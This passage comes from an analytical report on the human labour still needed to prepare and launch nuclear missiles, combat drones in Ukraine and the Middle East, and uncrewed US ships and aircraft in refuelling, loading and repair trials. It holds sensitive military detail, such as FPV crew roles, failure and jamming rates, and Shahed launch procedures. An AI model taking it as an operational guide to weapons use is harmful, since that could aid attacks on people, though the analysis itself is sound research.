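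That would roughly halve the number of launch crews, but every missile would still need a crew. The first Sentinels may not be ready before 2033, and the Air Force's Minuteman office has concluded that the Minuteman missiles could stay in service until 2050.

China and India may be starting to do in peacetime some of the manual work they would otherwise do in a crisis. For decades China kept warheads, missiles and launchers apart. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and American officials have privately suggested that Chinese submarines may carry nuclear warheads on patrol. No public evidence shows warheads on the silo missiles. If China put one warhead on each of 100 missiles, the deployed share of its warheads would rise from 5 percent to about 22 percent.

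China is also building a system to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. The Pentagon says China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. This plan makes sense only if the warheads are already mounted on the missiles, since there would be no time to fetch them from a depot.

India has begun to store missiles in sealed canisters and send submarines on patrol. Kristensen and Korda infer that India may sometimes deploy about 12 warheads on one submarine, but they stress that this is very uncertain.

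North Korea is reducing the need to fuel missiles before launch. Crews may have to load liquid fuel into its older long-range missiles, but the Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19 use solid fuel. The time saved matters for a nuclear strike only if the missile carries a working warhead, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has produced one for its intercontinental missiles.

Other plans add aircraft that will each need a pilot and a ground crew. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters able to carry American nuclear bombs, which would give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role again from the early 2030s. France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable fighters by 2035.

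Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, is uncrewed only in the sense that a missile is. Nobody is aboard the torpedo, but the *Khabarovsk*, the submarine designed to carry it, has a crew. Russia says it tested Poseidon in October 2025.

### AI and the launch decision

Kristensen and Korda think that nuclear forces use AI mainly to predict when equipment will need maintenance, run training simulators and do routine monitoring. They assume that states do not use it for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Better maintenance forecasts might mean fewer visits to a silo, but technicians would still have to replace parts.

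Most policy commitments concern the decision to launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. General Assembly resolutions set expectations but do not bind states, so this one does not guarantee that any particular person stays in the process.

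At a meeting in February 2026, more than 60 specialists discussed what limits to place on AI in nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight possible uses they identified, from research and maintenance to directing nuclear forces. Participants considered research less risky and decision support potentially extremely risky. One panelist argued that slowness can be useful because diplomacy through human channels gives leaders time to step back. The report proposes explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions and suggests that AI companies could also adopt their own red lines. No government is required to follow these proposals.

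### How much is secret

Estimates for the United States are the most reliable. Kristensen and colleagues had estimated that the US stockpile held 3,708 warheads, and the number Washington declassified for September 2023 was 3,748. The analysts have had fewer chances to check their other estimates this way.

In March 2026 U.S. Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at approximately 4,600 warheads, against the analysts' 4,400. The American figure only partly confirms theirs, because they had raised their own estimate after seeing it. The number of non-strategic warheads is the most uncertain, and the U.S. government has put it at between 1,000 and 2,000 for several years. Israel's plutonium would be enough for 100 to 200 warheads, but analysts estimate that it has about 90 because they also consider how many aircraft and missiles could carry them. North Korea probably has material for at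 least 90 warheads but may have assembled only 60.

These doubts barely change the high-alert share because they mostly concern stored warheads. The share would be 18 to 19 percent if Russia had only 1,000 non-strategic warheads, and it remains about 17 to 18 percent if the American estimate of 4,600 is right.

The number of warheads on high alert is harder to check because no government publishes it. An older study for the UN's disarmament research institute, summarised by Kristensen in *New Report*, put the American and Russian total at about 1,800. Current figures imply about 2,000. The difference could reflect a real increase or better information.

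Outsiders are also losing some of the data behind these estimates. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing warhead numbers. In 2023, Russia and the United States stopped exchanging data under New START, the treaty that limited their long-range forces, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In March 2026, France announced that it would no longer disclose the size of its stockpile, which it plans to increase.

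Far less is public about the human steps than about the warheads. The United States describes its silo crews in general terms, but every nuclear state keeps the details of its launch procedures secret. One Russian regiment, at Yurya, has missiles that carry no warheads and probably serve as a backup for transmitting launch codes. The public does not know how much of that system would work without people. Pakistan's and Israel's stored weapons clearly require handwork, but outsiders do not know whether joining a warhead to a missile would take hours, days or longer.

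## Combat records from Ukraine and the Middle East: who still handles the drones

Uncrewed weapons now carry out most strikes at the Ukrainian front, but a small team prepares nearly every weapon by hand. The human work behind small drones is easier to see than the work behind a nuclear launch, most of which governments hide, because the drones carry cameras and Ukrainian crews send videos of their hits to the government.

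### The drone share of strikes

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but gives no counting method. Ukrainian officials have given shares ranging from 60 to 95 percent within a ten-month period.

The lowest Ukrainian estimate of the share of strikes carried out by drones, around 60 percent, comes from General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, in Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025). He repeated it two months later and credited artillery with the other 40 percent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's combat drone effectiveness jumps from 4% to 33%*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives higher shares in its review of 2025, *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*, and in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). The highest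 estimate comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, as reported in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

| Source | What the share measures | Drone share |
|---|---|---|
| Syrskyi, December 2025 | Strikes on front-line targets | about 60% |
| Syrskyi, February 2026 | Firepower at the front | about 60% |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, review of 2025 | Targets destroyed | over 80% |
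| CSIS, 2026 | Strike missions, both sides | about 80% |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, June 2026 | Targets hit | over 90% |
| Fedorov, September 2026 | Battlefield strikes | 95% |

Some of the rise is probably real, since the ministry's verified drone strikes grew from about 105,800 in January 2026 to more than 181,000 in May. But the officials also measure different things. Suppose drones and artillery each attack 100 times, and the drones hit 40 targets while the guns hit ten. Drones then account for half of the attacks and 80 percent of the hits, so Syrskyi and the ministry could both be right.

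Sources also use the same number for different measures. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* attributes 95 percent of Russian losses to drones, whereas Thomas attributes 95 percent of strikes to them.

Accounts from people close to the fighting suggest that drones cause a high share of casualties. Rob Lee, an American analyst who visits Ukrainian units, said on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* podcast in 2026 that the head surgeon of one Ukrainian corps estimated that small arms caused about 2 percent of its casualties. He also said that a couple of brigade commanders attributed all of their casualties to drones. The Kyiv Independent attributed around 80 percent of all battlefield casualties to small drones.

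Drones seem to destroy a smaller share of vehicles. Mandle (2026), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, attributed only 10 to 15 percent of destroyed vehicles to first-person-view (FPV) drones, and noted that mines or missiles had usually immobilised a tank before an FPV drone hit it. The article appeared in August 2026 but treats peace talks in 2025 as still to come, so its evidence is probably out of date. Its estimate also covers only FPV drones, while the official shares include all types.

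### How Ukraine counts a hit

Ukrainian units earn points for each confirmed hit and spend them on more drones in a government marketplace. *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post story published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, explains the rules. A unit is supposed to support each claim with at least two videos, typically from the attacking drone and a second drone watching the target. The point values are classified, but Fedorov wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. A Russian drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman, which suggests that Ukraine considers trained crews harder to replace.

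This system produces better evidence than a commander's guess, but units that get supplies for hits have a reason to claim doubtful ones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, argues that the true toll is higher than the count because his pilots include only losses verified in Delta, the army's battle-management software (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). The casualty figures also combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to the front.

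A drone can also get credit for a target that another weapon had already hit. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the vast majority of the team's flights were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already struck.

Published hit totals leave out failed missions. Ukrainian drones flew more than 304,000 missions in November 2025 and hit 81,500 targets, or about 27 for every 100 missions. Many of those drones were scouting or carrying supplies, so this ratio isn't a success rate. The totals also depend on the weather. On a foggy day in November 2026, the drone branch's count of Russian soldiers hit fell by 36 percent, from 688 to 437, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026).

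Headcounts can understate the human effort in drone warfare. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* reports that Ukraine's drone branch accounts for 35 percent of hits with 2.5 percent of the armed forces' personnel. The 2.5 percent excludes drone crews in ordinary brigades.

### Counting Russia's long-range drones

CSIS counts approximately 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles launched in Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. The Shahed is an Iranian one-way drone that Russia now builds itself.

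Drones made up a smaller share of the explosive weight than of the number of weapons. If each drone carried 50 kg of explosive and each missile 450 kg, drones delivered about 73 percent of the total weight. The true share was probably lower, because Russia mixes cheap decoys with its armed drones and published totals often include the decoys.

A count of launches also leaves out how many drones were shot down. In September 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put the interception rate at 90 to 95 percent for propeller-driven drones and around 60 percent for newer jet-powered ones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). At those rates, between 265 and 530 of 5,300 propeller drones would get through, as would about 1,100 of the more than 2,800 jet-powered drones Russia launched in August 2026. Russia could therefore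 do more damage with fewer launches and fewer people preparing them.

### One small-drone flight, by hand

Work on an FPV drone starts well behind the front. The International Legion for the Defence of Ukraine's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions* describes engineers who sort each delivery by size and radio frequency, reprogram the drones, fit the propellers and test-fly them unarmed. The tests catch dangerous faults such as a propeller that spins the wrong way, which can flip the drone over at take-off and could kill the crew if the drone were armed.

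People then take the drones to the launch point, often a bunker. StrategyPage's *Morale* calls this the most dangerous job, because enemy drones can attack anyone in the open.

Once the team has a target, someone connects a charged battery, and an explosives engineer mounts the warhead and checks the connections. According to RSI Europe, which trains drone teams, the engineer often has the most dangerous job when the team works from a fixed position, because it means leaving cover. In Jajcay's experience, about a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, and the team usually discovered it only at this stage. A software update fixed some of these drones, and the team stripped many others for parts.

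Jajcay's drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator beside the pilot watched video from other drones and gave directions aloud. RSI Europe considers the navigator the team's leader and the member who needs the most experience.

The radio link caused most of Jajcay's failures. So many teams shared a few frequencies that a crew sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Hills and buildings blocked the signal as the drone descended. A second drone can relay the signal from higher up, but it needs its own pilot, who also has to recover it and change its batteries.

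Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. Jajcay had not used one himself, but noted that such a drone can land beside a road and wait several hours, ready to strike a vehicle. The cable can snag, though, and it does not reduce the work of preparing the drone.

In 43 percent of the flights Jajcay's team launched, the drone hit its intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. About 3 percent failed because of Ukrainian jamming, at least 3 percent because of interference from other drones, and about 10 percent because the warhead did not explode. The remaining tenth presumably hit trees or power lines or ran out of battery. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when Jajcay also counted missions the team had to refuse because of weather, jamming or technical faults.

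These are one team's results from 2024 and 2025, and both drones and jammers have changed since. A quarter of the drones could not take off and 43 percent of the rest succeeded, so the team had to unpack and check about three drones by hand for every hit.

After each flight the drone is gone, and the engineer has to go out and prepare another.

### Team sizes and flights per day

RSI Europe's basic team has three members: a pilot, a navigator and an explosives engineer. A relay drone adds a fourth and a vehicle a fifth. RSI Europe sells training and so has an interest in large teams, but CSIS has no such interest and counts a similar three to six people. Each team also depends on at least one reconnaissance crew of two or three to find targets. That brings the total to five to nine people, though one reconnaissance crew can serve several teams.

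RSI Europe says a smaller team can work, but more slowly and with more mistakes. Its analyst Liudvikas Jaškūnas expects that six FPV drones will need six complete teams until swarm technology matures.

There seems to be no official figure for flights per team per day. StrategyPage reports that a busy team can use dozens of drones in a day. This is physically possible, since Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions, which would allow 48 missions in 12 hours with no waiting.

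The usual daily number is probably much lower. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a pilot who has flown since 2023 estimates that he has made several thousand flights. If that means 3,000 in two to three years, he averaged three or four a day, including days off.

Launching the drones could take surprisingly few people. Syrskyi estimated in 2025 that each side used 4,000 to 5,000 FPV drones a day. If the average team flew five a day, each side would need 800 to 1,000 teams, or between 2,400 and 6,000 people on duty. Relief crews, workshops, drivers and reconnaissance teams would add many more.

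These people are hard to replace quickly. The basic Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, and a sergeant quoted by Kyiv Post estimated that a trainee needs about 90 days of combat flying to become a decent pilot. Even if software replaced the pilots, the explosives engineers would still be needed, as would the Reaper's mechanics.

### Long-range one-way drones

A Shahed needs no pilot for an ordinary mission. Its software follows a programmed route for hundreds of kilometres and dives on fixed coordinates.

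Before that, a ground crew takes the drone off a truck, fits the warhead, fills the fuel tank and loads the route. They attach a small booster rocket and set the drone on a rail or rack. At launch, the rocket pushes the drone into the air and drops away, and the petrol engine takes over.

This takes little labour for the distance and damage involved. Russia's 5,300 drones in October 2025 averaged about 171 a day. If each took four people an hour, the work would occupy about 86 people a day on eight-hour shifts. The four people and the hour are guesses, but even five times as much labour would be a small demand on an army of Russia's size. The estimate excludes factory workers and truck drivers.

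The Iranian version can also launch from a rack of five on the back of a truck. A full rack is a simple launch box, with five ready rounds that could take off one after another. A stored Shahed belongs in Group 3 because people must fuel and arm it. Once on the rack, it moves to Group 2 if the launch command can come from a distance. It is unclear from public accounts how long crews keep racks loaded.

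Some Shaheds are remotely controlled rather than fully programmed. In November 2026 Defense Express reported that Ukraine had built an electronic-warfare shield over Kyiv against these drones. Remote control lets an operator steer a drone towards a moving target, but it also makes the drone vulnerable to jamming.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters flew out of trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers standing in the open. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, far beyond the range of any small drone.

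Ukraine's security service, the SBU, ran the operation. Zelensky said preparation took one year, six months and nine days. Agents smuggled the drones into Russia and later hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins. People finished all the manual work before trucks carried the cabins towards the bases.

The drivers apparently didn't know what they were carrying. Baza, a Russian Telegram channel with links to the security services, reported that they gave investigators similar accounts. They said a businessman had hired them to deliver cabins, and some said they then received calls telling them where to park. The drivers had a strong motive to deny knowing about the drones, and the channel's sources may have had their own motives. But the account is plausible, because anyone who knew about the drones could have exposed the plan.

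At the chosen time, the roofs opened by remote command and the drones took off. Zelensky said there were 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The pilots reportedly steered them over Russia's mobile phone network. According to the SBU, when a drone lost its signal, software took over and flew it along a planned route.

The drones reached four bases: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo, both nearer Moscow. An attack on a fifth, Ukrainka in the Far East, failed, reportedly because the truck caught fire first.

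The SBU claimed it hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 were hit, and about ten of those destroyed. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting damaged aircraft. Even the lower estimate was a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers.

Because the manual work was finished well in advance, someone who took control of the drones on the last morning would not have needed anyone at the trucks. They could have launched at most 117 flights, and fewer with each day they waited unless something kept the batteries charged.

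The SBU had its own agents in Russia to prepare the weapons for Spiderweb, so the operation was not a digital capture. The drivers are the more relevant precedent, because they did necessary physical work for an attack they apparently knew nothing about, as soldiers might if they followed forged orders.

### One-way drones and uncrewed boats in the Middle East

The United States first used one-way attack drones in combat against Iran in 2026. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced that Task Force Scorpion Strike had fired them during Operation Epic Fury. The drone, LUCAS, is modelled on Iran's Shahed.

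Central Command had earlier described several ways to launch LUCAS, including catapults, rocket-assisted take-off and vehicles. In a December 2025 test, sailors launched one from the deck of the USS Santa Barbara. All these methods can work without a runway, but people still have to fuel the drone and place it on its launcher. Central Command's announcement of the drones' first use in combat gave no total to compare with Russia's launches.

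Uncrewed boats also took part in the campaign. One of them, a Corsair, picked up two American helicopter pilots after a crash near Oman in June. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited the rescue largely to sailors on piers and watch floors who manage the network of uncrewed vessels (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*).

Armed drones have spread well beyond these two wars. Vision of Humanity counts more than 42,000 drone strike events worldwide in 2025, up from 364 in 2018.

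### Robots on the ground

*Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reported that Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January. The figure comes from the same points system as the drone hits. It covers only successful missions, so it excludes robots that broke down or hit a mine on the way out.

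The vast majority of these missions were supply runs. FPV drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for trucks, so robots carry food and ammunition forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Large drones also deliver supplies, and according to Lee they drop almost all the food and ammunition that soldiers in the most forward positions use.

Uncrewed vehicles now do much of the transport over the last few kilometres to the front, a job that long required drivers. People still load the vehicles and usually unload them too.

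Armed robots are rarer. In early November 2026 Russian Telegram channels described an attack by 28 of them near Lyman in eastern Ukraine, which Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* summarised:

| Robots | Weapon |
|---|---|
| 2 | An automatic grenade launcher |
| 18 | Two AT-4 anti-tank launchers each |
| 8 | An explosive charge that destroys the robot too |

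The AT-4 is a disposable tube that fires once, so the 18 robots had 36 shots between them before somebody would have had to fit new tubes. The eight exploding robots could attack only once each. Only the two grenade launchers could keep firing for long, until their ammunition ran out.

Russian sources say Russian forces repelled the attack, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won. Russia had an interest in reporting a victory, and perhaps in exaggerating the size of the force it beat. Axe expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

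Zelensky has described a more successful attack, in which robots and drones alone took a Russian position and its defenders surrendered. He gave no place or date, so the Washington Post could not verify it, and he did not say whether Ukraine kept the position. Lee thinks infantry still have to go to a captured position and hold it.

Loss figures for ground robots are unreliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ones in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The two tallies must use different counting rules. By Ukraine's account, the losses have forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again.

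### Software for the last seconds of flight

Many newer drones can finish an attack after they lose contact with the pilot. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and image-recognition software keeps the drone on course even if the radio signal fades or a jammer blocks it. Caine said in September 2026 that some FPV drones in Ukraine now do this. CSIS describes target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine.

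Last-second guidance directly addresses enemy jamming, the largest cause of failure in Jajcay's records. If it had saved half of the flights his team lost to jamming, and those flights had then succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43 percent to about 53 percent. The team would have needed fewer drones per hit but the same number of people per launch.

Other software helps find targets. The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone used in Ukraine, draws boxes around objects that match what the operator asked for. Lee noted that it produces false positives, so the operator's judgment still matters. Vision of Humanity reports that the Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack without satellite navigation or a radio link.

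Sources disagree about whether any fielded drone can attack without an operator, partly because their wording is loose. CSIS says that none can, but warns later in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" has a looser meaning in the second. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told 80,000 Hours that people remotely control most drones in Ukraine and that the drones do not work together.

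Ground robots may be catching up. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reported a combat mission of nearly 20 km in which a robot drove itself. The Ukrainian government backs UNITED24, which has a reason to promote such firsts, and this was only one mission, compared with 31,398 in October.

For now, software is reducing the number of pilots needed faster than it is replacing them. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The flight can take more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot connects to each drone only for the few minutes it takes to line up the strike. The Institute for the Study of War reported a similar claim from a source in Russia's arms industry, who said AI lets one operator switch between several FPV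 drones in flight.

Having one pilot fly several drones doesn't reduce the ground crew. Suppose each heavy drone needs two people to load bombs and change batteries. Five drones with a pilot each then take 15 people, while five drones sharing one pilot take 11, ten of whom are ground crew.

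## Trials of machines that refuel, reload and run weapons

The U.S. military has tested several machines, mostly at sea, that could take over some of the physical work around a weapon. A ship has sailed 1,100 nautical miles with nobody aboard, and a robotic connector has refuelled a small boat. Airmen still load missiles onto the newest uncrewed jets by hand.

Most of these trials were demonstrations, which show that a machine can do a job under conditions its developers chose. Far fewer of the machines have been fielded, meaning that ordinary units use them in their normal work.

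### Sailing

The *Defiant* is a 55-metre ship without bunks, a kitchen or passageways. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, had it built to test whether a ship could work in the open ocean with no crew. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, the ship reached the Pacific from Washington state on 4 September 2025 and arrived in southern California four days later. It covered another 1,000 nautical miles that month, and also docked and left harbour by itself several times. Engineers spent the winter making it more reliable. It returned to the water in February 2026, and in late March it was still in acceptance trials for its navigation and machinery software. DARPA's log does not give the number of people who monitored the ship from shore.

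DARPA designed the *Defiant* to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives a lower figure of up to 90 days. A voyage of about five days is weak evidence for either. Under the failure formula given earlier, a ship that averages 1,000 hours between disabling faults would have an 89 percent chance of finishing a five-day voyage, but only a 12 percent chance of finishing a 90-day voyage. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing 90 days, it would have to average about 20,500 hours between such faults, or more than two years.

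The T38 Devil Ray, a fast uncrewed boat, operated in the Pacific for 192 hours without an escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). For two of those eight days, it deliberately used only one of its two engines. It also dealt with rough seas, commercial traffic and long periods of limited communication, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops*.

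The U.S. Navy has also begun to use uncrewed ships outside trials. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported the first deployment of a medium-sized one in October. The ship, the Seahawk, sails with an aircraft carrier's escort group. Its sister ship, the Sea Hunter, sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by itself, according to the manufacturer's account in Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* (2026).

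The Seahawk is there to extend the group's view of the surrounding sea, so its deployment provides little evidence about armed ships. As Barrett noted, the Navy still describes both vessels as research prototypes.

### Flying and aiming

Remotely flown aircraft such as the Reaper have been in service for decades, so newer trials test harder jobs. In July 2026 the YFQ-44A Fury, one of the U.S. Air Force's two new uncrewed fighters, fired its first air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the target as digital, so there was no real aircraft to hit. The manufacturer, Anduril, told TWZ that its software received the target's track and that a human operator then gave the aircraft its task.

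Software has made more difference to aiming in Ukraine. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for only $300 per drone. Crews use the software daily, although the strikes are still not very precise.

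### Refuelling

DARPA first tested a way to refuel an uncrewed ship in December 2024. DARPA's *Automated Fueling-At-Sea Test Completed for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Program* (2024) reports that one vessel passed a fuelling probe to another while the people on the receiving ship only watched. In September 2025 the *Defiant* repeated the exercise with nobody aboard, though the supply vessel pumped water instead of fuel. The method still needs people on the supply vessel.

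The best trial so far took place off Virginia on 11 August 2026. A crewed support ship, the USNS Vindicator, towed a floating robotic connector that caught the T38, refuelled it and released it. Seapower's *Naval Warfare Center Showcases Unmanned Refueling at Sea* (2026) reported dozens of full cycles that day and about 100 connections over several days. The team had gone from idea to sea trial in seven months. It transferred 400 gallons of fuel in total, an average of less than 17 gallons per cycle if there were at least 24 cycles, so the trial was a better test of connecting the boat than of filling it.

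A month later the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled the Seahawk by the older method of putting people aboard the uncrewed ship. This was the Navy's second such attempt of the year. Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* describes the first, in which an oiler supplied the Seahawk through a hose from its stern. Robotic refuelling has only been demonstrated, and the ship the Navy deployed still depends on sailors to refuel.

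The MQ-25 Stingray is an uncrewed tanker designed to refuel other aircraft in flight. A prototype did this in 2021, and Forces News' *MQ-25 Stingray* credits it as the first uncrewed aircraft to do so. The version meant for service had made only two test flights by July 2026, according to Satam (2026), in *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight*. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) reported that in October the carrier USS Ronald Reagan controlled one from more than 2,100 miles away. Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* describes preparations for its first visit to a carrier. Sailors will still have to fuel the tanker itself on deck once it enters service.

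Progress on robotic refuelling on the ground seems to have stalled. An old article, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Robotic Refueling System Scores Another Test Success*, describes a remotely controlled prototype at Tyndall Air Force Base that used cameras and sensors to find an aircraft and connect a nozzle. Yet when the Air Force tried out its uncrewed fighters at Creech Air Force Base in July 2026, Air Force photographs showed an airman refuelling a Fury.

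### Loading and arming

During the Fury's trial flights in April 2026, airmen still loaded and unloaded its weapons and checked the aircraft before and after each flight. They shared the maintenance with Anduril technicians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Defence Industry Europe reported that a small number of maintainers with limited training could prepare the aircraft for repeated flights.

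A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* (2026) shows airmen loading dummy missiles at the base. According to UK Defence Journal, the exercise was meant to move both new fighters from test conditions to operational crews. The Air Force was trying to reduce the ground crew rather than eliminate it, and wanted to confirm that the aircraft need less equipment and support at remote bases.

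Airmen load the B-52 bomber using a hydraulic lift that they partly operate with a hand wrench. In July 2026 they tested a kit that replaces the wrench with a remote-controlled motor, as Green describes in *AFGSC tests munition loader defense tech to upgrade B-52 operations*. The kit costs less than $1,000 and could save about 25 minutes each time. The Air Force has not decided whether to buy it, and airmen would still do the rest of the loading as they do now.

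Cargo loading is further along. The robotics company Stratom (2026) announced in April that its autonomous pallet loader for Marine Corps helicopters was moving from prototype demonstrations to the tests that an aircraft system must pass before use. A pallet is easier to load than a missile, which needs a secure mount and working electrical connections as well as correct placement.

Some equipment delays reloading instead of automating it. The U.S. Marine Corps' NMESIS system includes a driverless truck that carries two anti-ship missiles and can fire them with nobody aboard. The truck belongs in Group 2 while loaded, but after two shots marines have to fit new missiles. Commercial docking stations can recharge a small quadcopter and relaunch it without anyone touching it. That is enough for a camera drone, but a drone that drops bombs would also need a machine to attach the next bomb.

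There is no clear public example of a robot arming a weapon in the field, perhaps more because of safety than difficulty. Pulling a pin or joining a connector is a simple movement, and a designer could replace many such steps with an electronic switch. Armed forces keep some of these steps manual so that a weapon cannot go off by mistake, as the Indian rule about missile connectors illustrates.

### Repair

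DARPA calls reliability the "new hardest problem" once a ship has no crew. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, gave Steckler the example of a seagull that flies into an engine's air intake. On an ordinary ship, sailors would remove the bird, inspect the engine and fix it. Gray had no obvious answer for a ship without sailors, an admission that is somewhat more credible because he has such ships to sell.

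So far, engineers have mostly tried to postpone repairs. The *Defiant* is due to test a power system made of four separate 200-kilowatt generators, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026). Another supplier, Arc, is building an electrical system that should work around some faults by itself. It will also let operators switch on high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to need a technician on site. Both descriptions come from the companies, and neither system has a published record at sea on this ship.

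Spare generators help a lot at first. Suppose a ship has four generators, each of which fails every 1,000 hours on average, and can get home on any one of them. If each has a chance p of lasting the voyage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

| Length of voyage | One generator | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 49% | 93% |
| 90 days | 12% | 39% |

These failure rates are invented, and dirty fuel could stop all four generators at once. Even in the good case, spares only delay the need for someone to repair or replace something.

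### Which steps are closest to automation

The table ranks the steps from most to least automated.

| Step | Best trial or use | Work that people still do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming | Guidance software on drones in Ukraine | Choose most targets | Routine use |
| Sailing and flying | The Seahawk's deployment; Reaper flights | Monitor, and service between trips | In use |
| Refuelling at sea | About 100 connections with the T38, August 2026 | Crew the supply ship | Demonstration |
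| Refuelling on the ground | Remote-controlled nozzle at Tyndall | Nearly all of it | Old prototype |
| Loading | Motor for the B-52 loader, July 2026 | Nearly all of it | Tool under evaluation |
| Repair | Spare generators and remote restarts | All actual repairs | Early trials |
| Arming | No clear public example | Nearly all of it | None known |

The trials broadly show that, as expected, moving and aiming are automated first and arming and repair last. Arming and repair lag for different reasons. A military that accepted more risk of accidents could probably automate much of its arming within a few years, mainly by redesigning the weapons. Repair is harder because faults vary so much, and a robot would have to find the problem, reach it and have the right part.

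The order of the middle rows is less certain. Nearly all of this evidence is American, and armed forces and companies publicise their successes more readily than their failures. China, for example, could have tested a missile-loading robot without announcing it.

### What slows adoption down

A machine that succeeds in trials still faces obstacles before it enters service. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied these obstacles for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, which published his paper in August 2026. He used autonomous drones as a case study and drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He identified eight partly overlapping barriers and judged how each would change in an all-out war with an equal opponent such as China.

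Steckler did not divide the barriers into physical and organisational ones, but his examples make it possible:

| Barrier | Example | Kind | In a major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers that the best software needs | Physical | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired helicopters with an unsuitable drone until 2025 | Organisational | Gives way after early resistance |
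| Bureaucratic processes | Slow and complicated purchasing rules | Organisational | Speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk | Organisational | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Dependence on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Physical | Output grows, but some parts stay scarce |
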